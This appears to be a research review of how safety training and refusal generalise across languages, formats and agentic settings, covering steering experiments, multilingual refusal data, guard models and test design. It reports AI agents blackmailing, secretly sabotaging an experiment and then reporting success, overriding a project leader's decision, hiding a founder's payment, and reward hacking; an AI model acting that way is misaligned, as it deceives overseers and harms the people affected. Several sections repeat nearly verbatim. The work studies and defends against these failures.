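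Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for separate mechanisms in *Says Block, Still Acts*. They gave three models with 24 to 32 billion parameters scenarios in which a tool call was possible but against the rules. In one version the model labelled the call ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the other it chose its next action. A classifier trained on activations from the labelling task could still detect forbidden calls while the model was choosing an action, with a peak AUC between 0.76 and 0.88, depending on the model.

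The researchers then steered the models towards BLOCK. This reliably changed the label but shifted the preference for the forbidden action only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as steering along a direction computed from the action choice. In another test, the model wrote BLOCK and then chose an action in the same text. Steering the earlier judgement affected the later choice no more than a random change did.

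The comparison is biased towards the action direction, because Chen and colleagues built that direction to shift the same preference they measured. A BLOCK label also differs from a refusal, and the experiment scored preferences among listed actions without letting the model act. Even so, the lack of any effect beyond that of a random change is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism that both judges an action and prevents it.

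The results do not fit complete separation between refusing in words and refusing to act either. Writing BLOCK into the prompt strongly shifted the models away from the forbidden action, and the direction derived from written refusals changed tool calls in four of Nawal and colleagues' models. The higher-threshold explanation accounts for the most results with the fewest added assumptions, provided that the threshold summarises several processes rather than being a single setting inside the model. In some models, a weaker signal adds to the problem. The evidence for separate control of words and actions is stronger in Llama-3.1-70B.

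### What can these models reveal about frontier ones?

The models in these experiments have between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Size alone may not be a great obstacle to carrying findings from smaller models to larger ones. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) found directions linked to unsafe tool calls in models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and translated them into larger models from the same families, using a mapping learned from harmless requests. They report that the translated directions also changed unsafe tool use in the larger models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. For instance, Ministral-3-14B normally refused to screen out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods, but proposed the tool call when the researchers added a direction translated from the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family.

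Differences in design may matter more. The neuron result did not hold in the one mixture-of-experts model, a design that many of the largest open models use. Rodríguez and colleagues switched off extended reasoning where they could, and Gupta and colleagues ran their models without it. Frontier agents, however, often reason at length before acting. A model that reasons first writes its judgement into the text it reads before choosing an action, and Chen and colleagues found that a written judgement influences action far more than the activations behind it.

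An agent may state the danger in its reasoning and still cause harm. In the booking tests by Zhou and colleagues, one DeepSeek agent stated the conflict in its reasoning in 81% to 87% of the runs in which it went on to do harm. The other reasoning models that the researchers checked did so in 50% to 69% of such runs. Much newer and more capable models therefore also sometimes recognise a danger and act anyway, but we cannot tell from their behaviour which of the three explanations is responsible.

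For proprietary models, the only evidence is behavioural. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% to 44% of Nawal and colleagues' harmful requests, and for 93% to 99% of requests to summarise the same pages, so their decisions to use a tool clearly depend on what the user wants to do. Only the developers, or researchers with access to the activations, could test whether those decisions rely on the same mechanism as written refusals.

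## What kinds of safety training carry over to settings they did not cover?

Safety training can improve a model's behaviour in languages and formats that its training data did not include. English examples have made models safer in many other languages, and chats about ethical dilemmas have made agents less likely to blackmail people. But other safety training has improved behaviour only in chat, left large gaps in particular languages, or made models refuse harmless requests. The content and quality of the examples seem to matter at least as much as how closely they resemble the new setting.

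### English training that worked in other languages

An early success came from training models to avoid toxic language rather than to refuse requests. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six multilingual models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which here made the models more likely to produce the non-toxic continuation and less likely to produce the toxic one. They tested the models on prompts in 17 languages that invited toxic continuations, sampling 25 continuations per prompt.

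mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of prompts before training and 3.9% after. The larger models improved less. Llama 3 8B, for example, went from 64.2% to 20.1%. Li and colleagues think this is because they adjusted less than 2% of the parameters in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training also made the models' text somewhat less fluent.

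The researchers traced the transfer to neurons that both respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words in several languages. Training in English made these neurons less active, which reduced toxicity in the other languages too. Transfer was weakest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. It was stronger in languages whose sentences the model could more easily match with their English translations, a sign that it represents those languages and English similarly.

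Earlier studies found that safety training in English gave limited protection against malicious requests in other languages, including Chinese. Refusal may be harder to transfer because the model has to judge a request and then give a different kind of answer, whereas avoiding toxic text may require little more than suppressing certain words. The 17 languages also included no low-resource languages, in which refusal has often been weakest.

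In December 2024, OpenAI reported more encouraging results for refusal using deliberative alignment, which teaches a reasoning model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to think about the relevant policy before answering. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues reported that this training generalised from English to other languages and to encoded requests. One possible reason is that a reasoning model can translate or decode a request before judging it. A later study, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model produced by pretraining. Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion about Claude.

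### Teaching Claude why

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail by Claude 4 models in fictional tests. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have encouraged it, or the models might have fallen back on pretraining in situations that safety training barely covered. The researchers came to favour the third explanation, which the first section describes. Pretraining data include many science-fiction stories about AIs that behave badly, and Claude may have treated the test as the opening of one.

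The remedies were tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or on their base models. Both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have learned about it during pretraining. The main measure was the average rate of misconduct across three kinds of scenario, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

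The most obvious remedy was to train on situations like the test. Claude generated dilemmas in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though each one showed the right choice in a very similar situation.

The researchers then improved the responses by giving Claude extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to acknowledge uncertainty about the right action and to work openly within established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The new responses discussed ethics more often instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3%.

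In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the AI for advice. The AI uses no tools and takes no action itself. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
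|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

The benefit of training on the advice depended heavily on the advice's quality. In the final step of producing it, Claude reviewed each conversation and rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, training on the advice barely helped (last row), so neither the chat format nor the subject of ethical dilemmas was enough by itself.

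Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. But rewriting the advice may also have made it more accurate or thorough, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. A stricter test would train two models on the same recommendations and include the reasons for only one of them.

The advice also improved behaviour in many other situations. The model trained on it had the lowest overall rate of misconduct in an automated audit of these situations, lower than the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of dilemmas like the test. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test, but did not train Claude Opus 4.5 on them. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations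 far from that training. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models also differ in other ways.

#### Testing the pretraining explanation

If the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, teaching it to expect AIs to behave well should reduce misconduct. The researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them written to resemble the tests. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

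These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because documents about good character might reduce misconduct whatever originally caused it. A model that received none of the documents also behaved better as it went through reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which is some evidence that this kind of training had not caused the problem.

A further experiment tested whether safety training needs more varied formats. The researchers started with chat exercises in which a user makes a harmful request. They kept the user's message the same but added descriptions of tools that were not useful for the request, and made the standing instructions more complex and varied. With these changes, misconduct in the blackmail-style tests fell faster during training, even though the training exercises never required the model to act as an agent. The report's introduction calls the reduction substantial,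 but the detailed results describe the improvement as "small but significant". Because the tools and instructions changed together, the tools may account for only part of the improvement.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mostly with Claude's Sonnet and Haiku models, tested a limited set of scenarios, and do not fully understand why some of the methods work. Anthropic has used these techniques in every released model since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, but it also changed other parts of training. The experiments measured harm that the model initiates, so they do not show whether training on advice about ethical dilemmas would make a model refuse harmful requests more often in Yoruba or in a long conversation.

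### Where safety training fell short

Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in November 2025. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in how a task is scored, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to do this on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts restored good behaviour in chats but not in agentic tasks.

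The advice dataset also consisted of chats, but it did improve agents' behaviour. This may be because its chats dealt with hard ethical choices and gave reasons. The models also differed before the chat training. Those in the reward-hacking study had learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded, while Claude Sonnet 4 may only have lacked training for the situations in which it misbehaved. Neither study compared the two kinds of chat training on the same model.

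Good results on the blackmail tests also do not guarantee good behaviour in new dilemmas. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used an automated auditor to look for new failures in models from six developers. In simulated workplaces, some agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

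One scenario cast the model as a research agent at an AI company. The agent had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection, but the project leader had decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a crucial input with zeros so the experiment would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions.

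In 100 runs of this scenario, the five Claude models never interfered secretly, but in 39 runs they blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Opus 4.7 did this in 2 of its 20 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13. Anthropic had been using the newer training methods since Opus 4.5, the oldest of the five. The methods may have contributed to this openness, but they did not stop the models from overriding people.

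In another scenario, a founder was closing down a company, and GPT-5.5 helped him hide a $35,000 payment to himself. It left the payment out of a reply to an investor and deleted it from a spreadsheet, but refused to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved it. In a different run of the same scenario, it recognised that the proposed message to investors was misleading and refused to send it.

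Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adapted some scenarios to particular models, so their rates do not estimate how often such failures would happen in ordinary use and cannot be used to rank the models. They also chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention that it might be in a test, but a model can suspect this without writing it down.

### Can refusals in text teach a model not to act?

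The advice data taught ethical judgement in general. Nawal and colleagues trained seven open models on a much narrower set of 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples included a tool call. The researchers then gave each model a tool for fetching web pages and tested it on 296 other harmful requests.

The training clearly reduced the rate of harmful calls in three models, by 19.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 in Hermes-3-8B and 61.5 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. Given the rates measured before training, about 51%, 30% and 28% of harmful requests, respectively, would still lead to a call. The three models continued to fetch pages for 95% to 99% of harmless requests.

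The models follow the same order as in the previous section's steering experiment, where adding a direction learned from written refusals reduced harmful calls most in Mistral-Nemo, less in Hermes and least in Llama. Text-only training may therefore work best in models where written refusal already strongly influences tool use. Three models are too few to establish this, but it would be easy to test on more.

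The other four models show how such training can go wrong. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fetched pages for only 81% of harmless requests, down from 100%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls. If a test had counted only harmful calls, some of this damage could have looked like an improvement in safety.

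Nawal and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot. They trained each of the seven models once, with the same settings, and different settings might have avoided some of the damage. Safety reminders in the standing instructions can reduce forbidden calls without retraining but, like retraining, they still leave many.

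## What kinds of safety training carry over to settings they did not cover?

Safety training can improve a model's behaviour in languages and formats it did not cover. English examples have made models safer in many other languages, and chats about ethical dilemmas have made agents less likely to blackmail people. But other safety training has improved behaviour only in chat, left large safety gaps in some languages, or made models refuse harmless requests. The content and quality of the examples seem to matter at least as much as their similarity to the new setting.

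### English training that worked in other languages

An early success involved reducing toxic language rather than training refusal. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six multilingual models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trained the models to favour the non-toxic continuation over the toxic one. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages that invited toxic continuations, and sampled 25 continuations per prompt.

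mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of prompts before training and 3.9% after. The larger models improved less, with Llama 3 8B going from 64.2% to 20.1%. Li and colleagues think this is because they adjusted less than 2% of the parameters in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training also made the models' text somewhat less fluent.

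The researchers traced the transfer to neurons that both respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words in several languages. Training in English made these neurons less active, which reduced toxicity in the other languages too. Transfer was weakest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. It was stronger in languages whose sentences the model could more easily match with their English translations, a sign that it represents the two languages similarly.

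Earlier studies found that training in English gave limited protection against malicious requests in other languages, including Chinese. Refusal may transfer less easily because the model has to judge a request and then give a different kind of answer, whereas avoiding toxic text may require little more than suppressing certain words. The 17 languages also included no low-resource languages, in which refusal has often been weakest.

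They tested remedies mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or on their base models. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have learned about it during pretraining. The main measure was the average rate of misconduct across three kinds of scenario, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

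The most obvious remedy was to train on situations like the test. Claude generated dilemmas in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. Although every transcript showed the right choice in a situation very similar to the test, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then improved the responses by giving Claude extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to acknowledge uncertainty about the right action and to work openly within established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The new responses discussed ethics more often instead of simply ignoring the chance to misbehave, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3%.

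In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the AI for advice. The AI only gives advice and uses no tools. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
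|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

The last row shows that the result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. As a final step in producing the advice, Claude reviewed each conversation and rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Training on the advice barely helped without this step, so neither the chat format nor the subject of ethical dilemmas was enough by itself.

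Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. But the rewriting may also have made the advice more accurate or thorough, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. A stricter test would train two models on the same recommendations and give reasons to only one.

Training on the advice also improved behaviour more widely. In an automated audit of many other situations, the model trained on it had the lowest overall rate of misconduct, lower than the rates for the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of dilemmas like the test. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not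 trained on them. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models also differ in other ways.

#### Testing the pretraining explanation

If the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, teaching it to expect better behaviour from AIs should reduce misconduct. The researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none written to resemble the tests. With a large enough collection of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

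These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because documents about good character might reduce misconduct whatever caused it. The behaviour of a model that received none of the documents also improved during reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which is some evidence that this kind of training had not caused the misconduct.

A further experiment tested whether safety training needs more varied formats. The researchers started with chat exercises in which a user makes a harmful request. They left the user's message unchanged but added descriptions of tools that were of no use for the request, and made the standing instructions more complex and varied. Misconduct in the blackmail-style tests fell faster during training, although the exercises never required the model to act as an agent. The report's introduction describes the reduction as substantial, but the detailed results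 describe it as "small but significant". Because the tools and instructions changed together, the tools may account for only part of the improvement.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mostly with Claude Sonnet and Haiku models, tested a limited set of scenarios, and do not fully understand why some of the methods work. Anthropic has used these techniques in every model released since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, but it also changed other parts of training. The experiments measured harm that the model initiates, so they do not show whether training on advice about ethical dilemmas would make a model refuse more harmful requests in Yoruba or in a long conversation.

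The advice dataset also consisted of chats, yet training on it improved agents' behaviour, possibly because it dealt with hard ethical choices and gave reasons. The models also differed before this training. Those in the reward-hacking study had already learned to cheat for rewards, while Claude Sonnet 4 may only have lacked training for the situations in which it misbehaved. Neither study compared the two kinds of chat training on the same model.

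Good results on the blackmail tests also do not guarantee good behaviour in new dilemmas. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used an automated auditor to look for new failures in models from six developers. In simulated workplaces, they found agents that secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

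In one scenario, the model played a research agent at an AI company. The agent had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection, but the project leader decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run, it replaced a crucial input with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions.

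The five Claude models never interfered secretly in 100 runs of this scenario. In 39 runs, however, they blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Opus 4.7 did this in 2 of its 20 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13. Anthropic had used the newer training methods since Opus 4.5, the oldest of the five. The methods may have contributed to this openness, but they did not stop the models from overriding people.

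In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself while he was closing down a company. It left the payment out of a reply to an investor and deleted it from a spreadsheet, but refused to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved it. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised that the proposed message to investors was misleading and refused to send it.

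### Does each language need its own safety data?

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested how much safety data in one language protects users of another. They created RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction other developers had removed, and used DPO to train them to prefer the refusals.

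The table shows attack success rates after training on different mixtures of languages. The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Examples | 8B model, high-resource | 8B model, lower-resource | 70B model, high-resource | 70B model, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
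| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English examples alone prevented most harmful answers in both groups, but attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model still succeeded 13.5% of the time in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training on all 12 languages reduced the success rate to below 1.5% in every language. This supports the paper's conclusion that English data are not enough, but the multilingual set was 12 times as large, so more English examples might have closed some of the gap.

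The smaller model fits that conclusion less well. In the lower-resource languages, English-only training left fewer harmful answers than training on all 12 languages. But it also made the smaller model much less likely to reply in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language counts as safe even if the user cannot read it.

Separate runs trained the smaller model on the same number of examples, all from one language. After training in Latvian, attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time in Latvian and 35.0% in English. After training in English, they succeeded 6.2% of the time in Latvian and 0.9% in English. English examples therefore protected against Latvian attacks slightly better than Latvian examples did, perhaps because the model was better at processing English examples. Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that safety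 transferred well between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

These models had received ordinary safety training before they lost their refusal direction, so the new training may have repaired an ability that already worked across languages. That could be easier than creating one. The main results also omit over-refusal rates, even though every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal.

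#### Multilingual data from templates

Neuwinger and colleagues included harmless requests in their training. To produce data in many languages, they had a language model replace the harmful words in an English request with labelled blanks, which left a template that the model would translate. The model then filled the blanks with harmful or harmless terms, so the same template could produce both a request to refuse and a similar one to answer.

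The models first learned from examples of refusals and helpful answers, mixed with general instructions, and then went through DPO on pairs of their own responses. The table shows the rates before training and after each stage. The first two measures are averages over languages, and the last is the share of school-level maths problems the model solved.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
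|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 50.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.8% → 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 67.9% → 68.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 75.6% → 76.2% |

All four models ended up giving fewer harmful answers. The first stage made three of them refuse more harmless requests, and the second stage reversed some or all of that increase. Even so, Olmo went from refusing almost no harmless requests to refusing a fifth of them. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, since experts disputed many of the "harmless" labels. Every model also became worse at maths, and Llama lost more than 15 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the quality of the general instructions in the mixture may have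 contributed.

The training data covered 44 languages, and the models improved almost as much in languages it left out. This is good evidence of transfer between languages, but weaker evidence of transfer to new kinds of request, because the same template method produced both the training and test prompts, though from different English originals. On a separate multilingual test of toxic text, two of the four models did slightly worse after training.

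#### Training only the parts that support refusal

Another approach is to retrain only the parts of a model that help it refuse. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that contribute more to refusals of harmful requests than to ordinary answers. They then identified connections between these neurons in neighbouring layers and called the resulting networks "safety pathways".

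Some pathways appeared both in English and in other languages. Replacing the activity of these shared pathways with its average for harmless requests raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 31% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B. Doing the same to random pathways barely changed the rate, so the shared pathways do help these models refuse.

The researchers next trained the models on harmful requests and safe responses in English and in translation. They updated only the parameters of the English safety pathways, which make up less than 1% of each model. For comparison, they also tried training an equal number of random pathways, the whole model, or a small set of parameters added with a common technique called LoRA. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail, the multilingual test from 2023.

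| What the researchers trained | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9% | 28.1% | 31.9% |
| Random pathways | 9.6% | 26.9% | 9.0% |
| Whole model | 8.7% | 24.5% | 8.9% |
| Added parameters (LoRA) | 2.5% | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| Safety pathways | 2.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Choosing the safety pathways made a large difference in Qwen, where every other method left a rate of at least 24%. It mattered much less in Gemma, where LoRA did equally well, and in Llama, where even random pathways achieved most of the improvement. The evidence for the paper's claim that success depends on where training changes a model rather than how much therefore comes mainly from Qwen.

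Miao and colleagues also left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data and tested the model in that language. On average over five languages, the attack success rate on MultiJail still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. It fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. Scores on multilingual maths and knowledge tests changed little. The main results do not show whether the models began to refuse more harmless requests, a particular concern because the training data contained only harmful ones. Conditional steering, described earlier, can also restore some refusals in low-resource languages without retraining.

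### Rewriting a request before judging it

Instead of extending safety training to every format, a developer can convert unusual inputs into a format that the training already covers. Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail that does this in three steps:

1. A model rewrites the input, including any images, as a plain English instruction without answering it.
2. The main model responds to the rewritten instruction.
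3. If that response is a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the main model answers the original input.

With this rewriting method, GPT-4o had the 6% attack success rate and 17% over-refusal rate described earlier for picture prompts. The researchers also tested NeMo Guardrails, a widely used Nvidia system in which a language model screens the conversation. It reduced attack success to 7% but led to refusals of 42% of harmless requests.

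Tests of Grok and DeepSeek showed that English is not the safest language for every model. Rewriting these models' inputs in English might catch few additional harmful requests, but it should not make the models less safe, because the guardrail only adds refusals and otherwise passes on the original input.

The guardrail still depends on accurate rewriting. A model that misreads or softens a request may produce an instruction that looks harmless, so Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the main model. The guardrail also requires more computation, since each request needs a rewrite and sometimes two responses. The researchers tested it on only one model from 2024 and two image formats. They did not test it on low-resource languages, long conversations or tool calls.

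### Do guard models have the same gaps?

A guard model can catch harm that the main model misses, but only if it can recognise that harm, and its training can be as narrow as the main model's. The clearest evidence across languages comes from *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025), which tested two defences with six models in ten languages.

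The first was a small classifier that blocks responses it classifies as unsafe. The researchers trained it on Qwen2.5-7B's responses to ordinary harmful requests and counted invalid responses as unsafe. On new responses from the same model, the best versions caught more than 90% of the unsafe ones, and about 13% of what they flagged was safe. On the other five models' responses to ordinary harmful requests, one of the best versions caught 89% of the unsafe ones, but 45% of what it flagged was safe. A safety classifier can therefore fail to transfer between models as well as between languages.

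The classifier's accuracy also varied by language, but this variation did not match the models' weaknesses. Its best and worst languages changed between versions. On responses to one kind of jailbreak, it did better in Telugu, Bengali and Swahili than in other languages, although most of the models gave more unsafe answers to ordinary harmful requests in those three languages. This is encouraging, because a classifier adds the most protection when it fails on different requests from the main model.

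The second defence prompted the model to check its own response. With GPT-4o, this removed at least 90% of unsafe responses to ordinary HarmBench requests in every language. With Llama-3.1-70B, it removed 89% in German but only 12% in Chinese and 22% in Bengali. Qwen2.5-7B became safer in Swahili but less safe in English, where unsafe responses rose from 11.5% to about 27%. The languages that were least safe before the check tended to remain least safe after it, as one would expect when the same model writes and checks the response.

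Guard models can also label the same text differently. When Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, they found noticeable differences between the labels of Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, and kept only the requests that both flagged as unsafe. The judge models in *ROK-FORTRESS* agreed less with human labels in Korean than in English. Researchers also use guard and judge models to select safety data for training, so if a guard misses a kind of harm in one language, examples of it may be left out.

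Atil and colleagues examined only text responses. If an agent made a forbidden tool call and then wrote a refusal, a guard that reads only the final message would miss the call. The guard would have to check each call before the software executes it.

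## How many settings must a safety evaluation cover?

Safety tests cannot prove that a model is safe in untested settings, however many settings they cover. But 40 well-chosen settings can cover every pair of conditions in a fairly broad test, and short runs can cost less than a cent each. Native speakers and realistic environments are usually harder to obtain than computing time. Broad testing is also limited because developers can train on the settings they test, and models may behave differently when they suspect a test.

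### Choosing which combinations to test

Suppose an evaluator wants to cover eight languages, four subjects, three versions of the standing instructions and five formats (a single message, a long conversation, an image, speech and a session with tools). That makes 8 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 480 combinations. With 200 harmful requests in each, the full test takes 96,000 runs.

Many of these runs may be unnecessary. If failures come from one factor, such as a language, or from two together, such as a language and tool use, the test only has to include every pair of values from different factors at least once. Software engineers call this pairwise testing. It needs at least 40 combinations here, because there are 8 × 5 = 40 pairs of language and format, and each combination covers only one such pair.

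Forty combinations are also enough to include every pair of values. One way to choose them is to number the languages from 0 to 7 and the formats from 0 to 4, and test every language in every format. The subject number is the remainder when the language number plus the format number is divided by 4. The instructions number is the remainder when the language number plus twice the format number is divided by 3. For example, language 6 in format 3 gets subject 1 and instructions 0.

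The table compares this design with smaller and larger ones. The costs assume about 0.7 cents a run, the rate Cartagena and Teixeira paid for their benchmark of forbidden tool calls (about $120 in fees for 17,496 planned runs).

| What the test is sure to include | Combinations | Runs | Approximate cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 8 | 1,600 | $11 |
| Every pair of values | 40 | 8,000 | $55 |
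| Every set of three values | 160 | 32,000 | $220 |
| Every combination | 480 | 96,000 | $660 |

Pairwise testing can miss failures that occur only when three factors combine. A model might handle legal requests in Yoruba, and legal requests with tools, but fail on legal requests in Yoruba with tools. The 40 combinations cover only 40 of the 160 possible sets of language, format and subject, so they have a three in four chance of missing a failure confined to one such set. These failures are plausible, since an attacker can change several things about a request at once. An evaluator who has reason to worry about a specific set can add it to the tests.

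The pairwise design is better at measuring each factor separately. Each language appears in five combinations of 200 runs, so it gets 1,000 runs in total. If the failure rate in a language is about 10%, its margin of error is roughly 2 percentage points, compared with 4 points for a single combination.

### What a clean result can hide

Suppose a model refuses all 200 harmful requests in one combination of language, subject and format. If its true failure rate is p and the outcomes are independent, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. After 200 requests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 requests without a failure.

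The calculation underestimates how high the failure rate could be when runs resemble one another. If the 200 runs consist of 20 requests run ten times each, and the model always treats a given request the same way, the test provides only 20 independent observations. The true failure rate over all such requests could then be as high as 14%. Testing new requests gives a better estimate of how often a model fails than repeating old ones, which measures how consistent it is.

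Cartagena and Teixeira ran each configuration three times and warn that their significance tests do not account for the similarity between these runs. As a check, they repeated the analysis 100 times, each time using one randomly chosen run per configuration. Of the 16 differences between standing instructions that were significant in their main test, 13 remained significant in all 100 repetitions.

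*AIR-BENCH Live* covers 335 kinds of risk with two prompts each in four languages, so it tests each model on 2,680 prompts but only eight for each kind of risk. Even if a model refuses all eight, its true failure rate for that risk could be 31%, and the range is wider still because the eight are the same two prompts in four languages. The benchmark is therefore much better at comparing models overall than at showing that a model is safe on any particular risk.

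### Is money the constraint?

At 0.7 cents a run, almost any research group could afford all 480 combinations. But Cartagena and Teixeira's runs were short, averaging one to three calls to the model, and their mock tools returned all the available data regardless of the query. Long conversations cost far more because the model reprocesses the earlier messages before each reply. Over 50 exchanges, it processes 2,500 messages in total, compared with one for a single request, although providers can reuse some of the computation.

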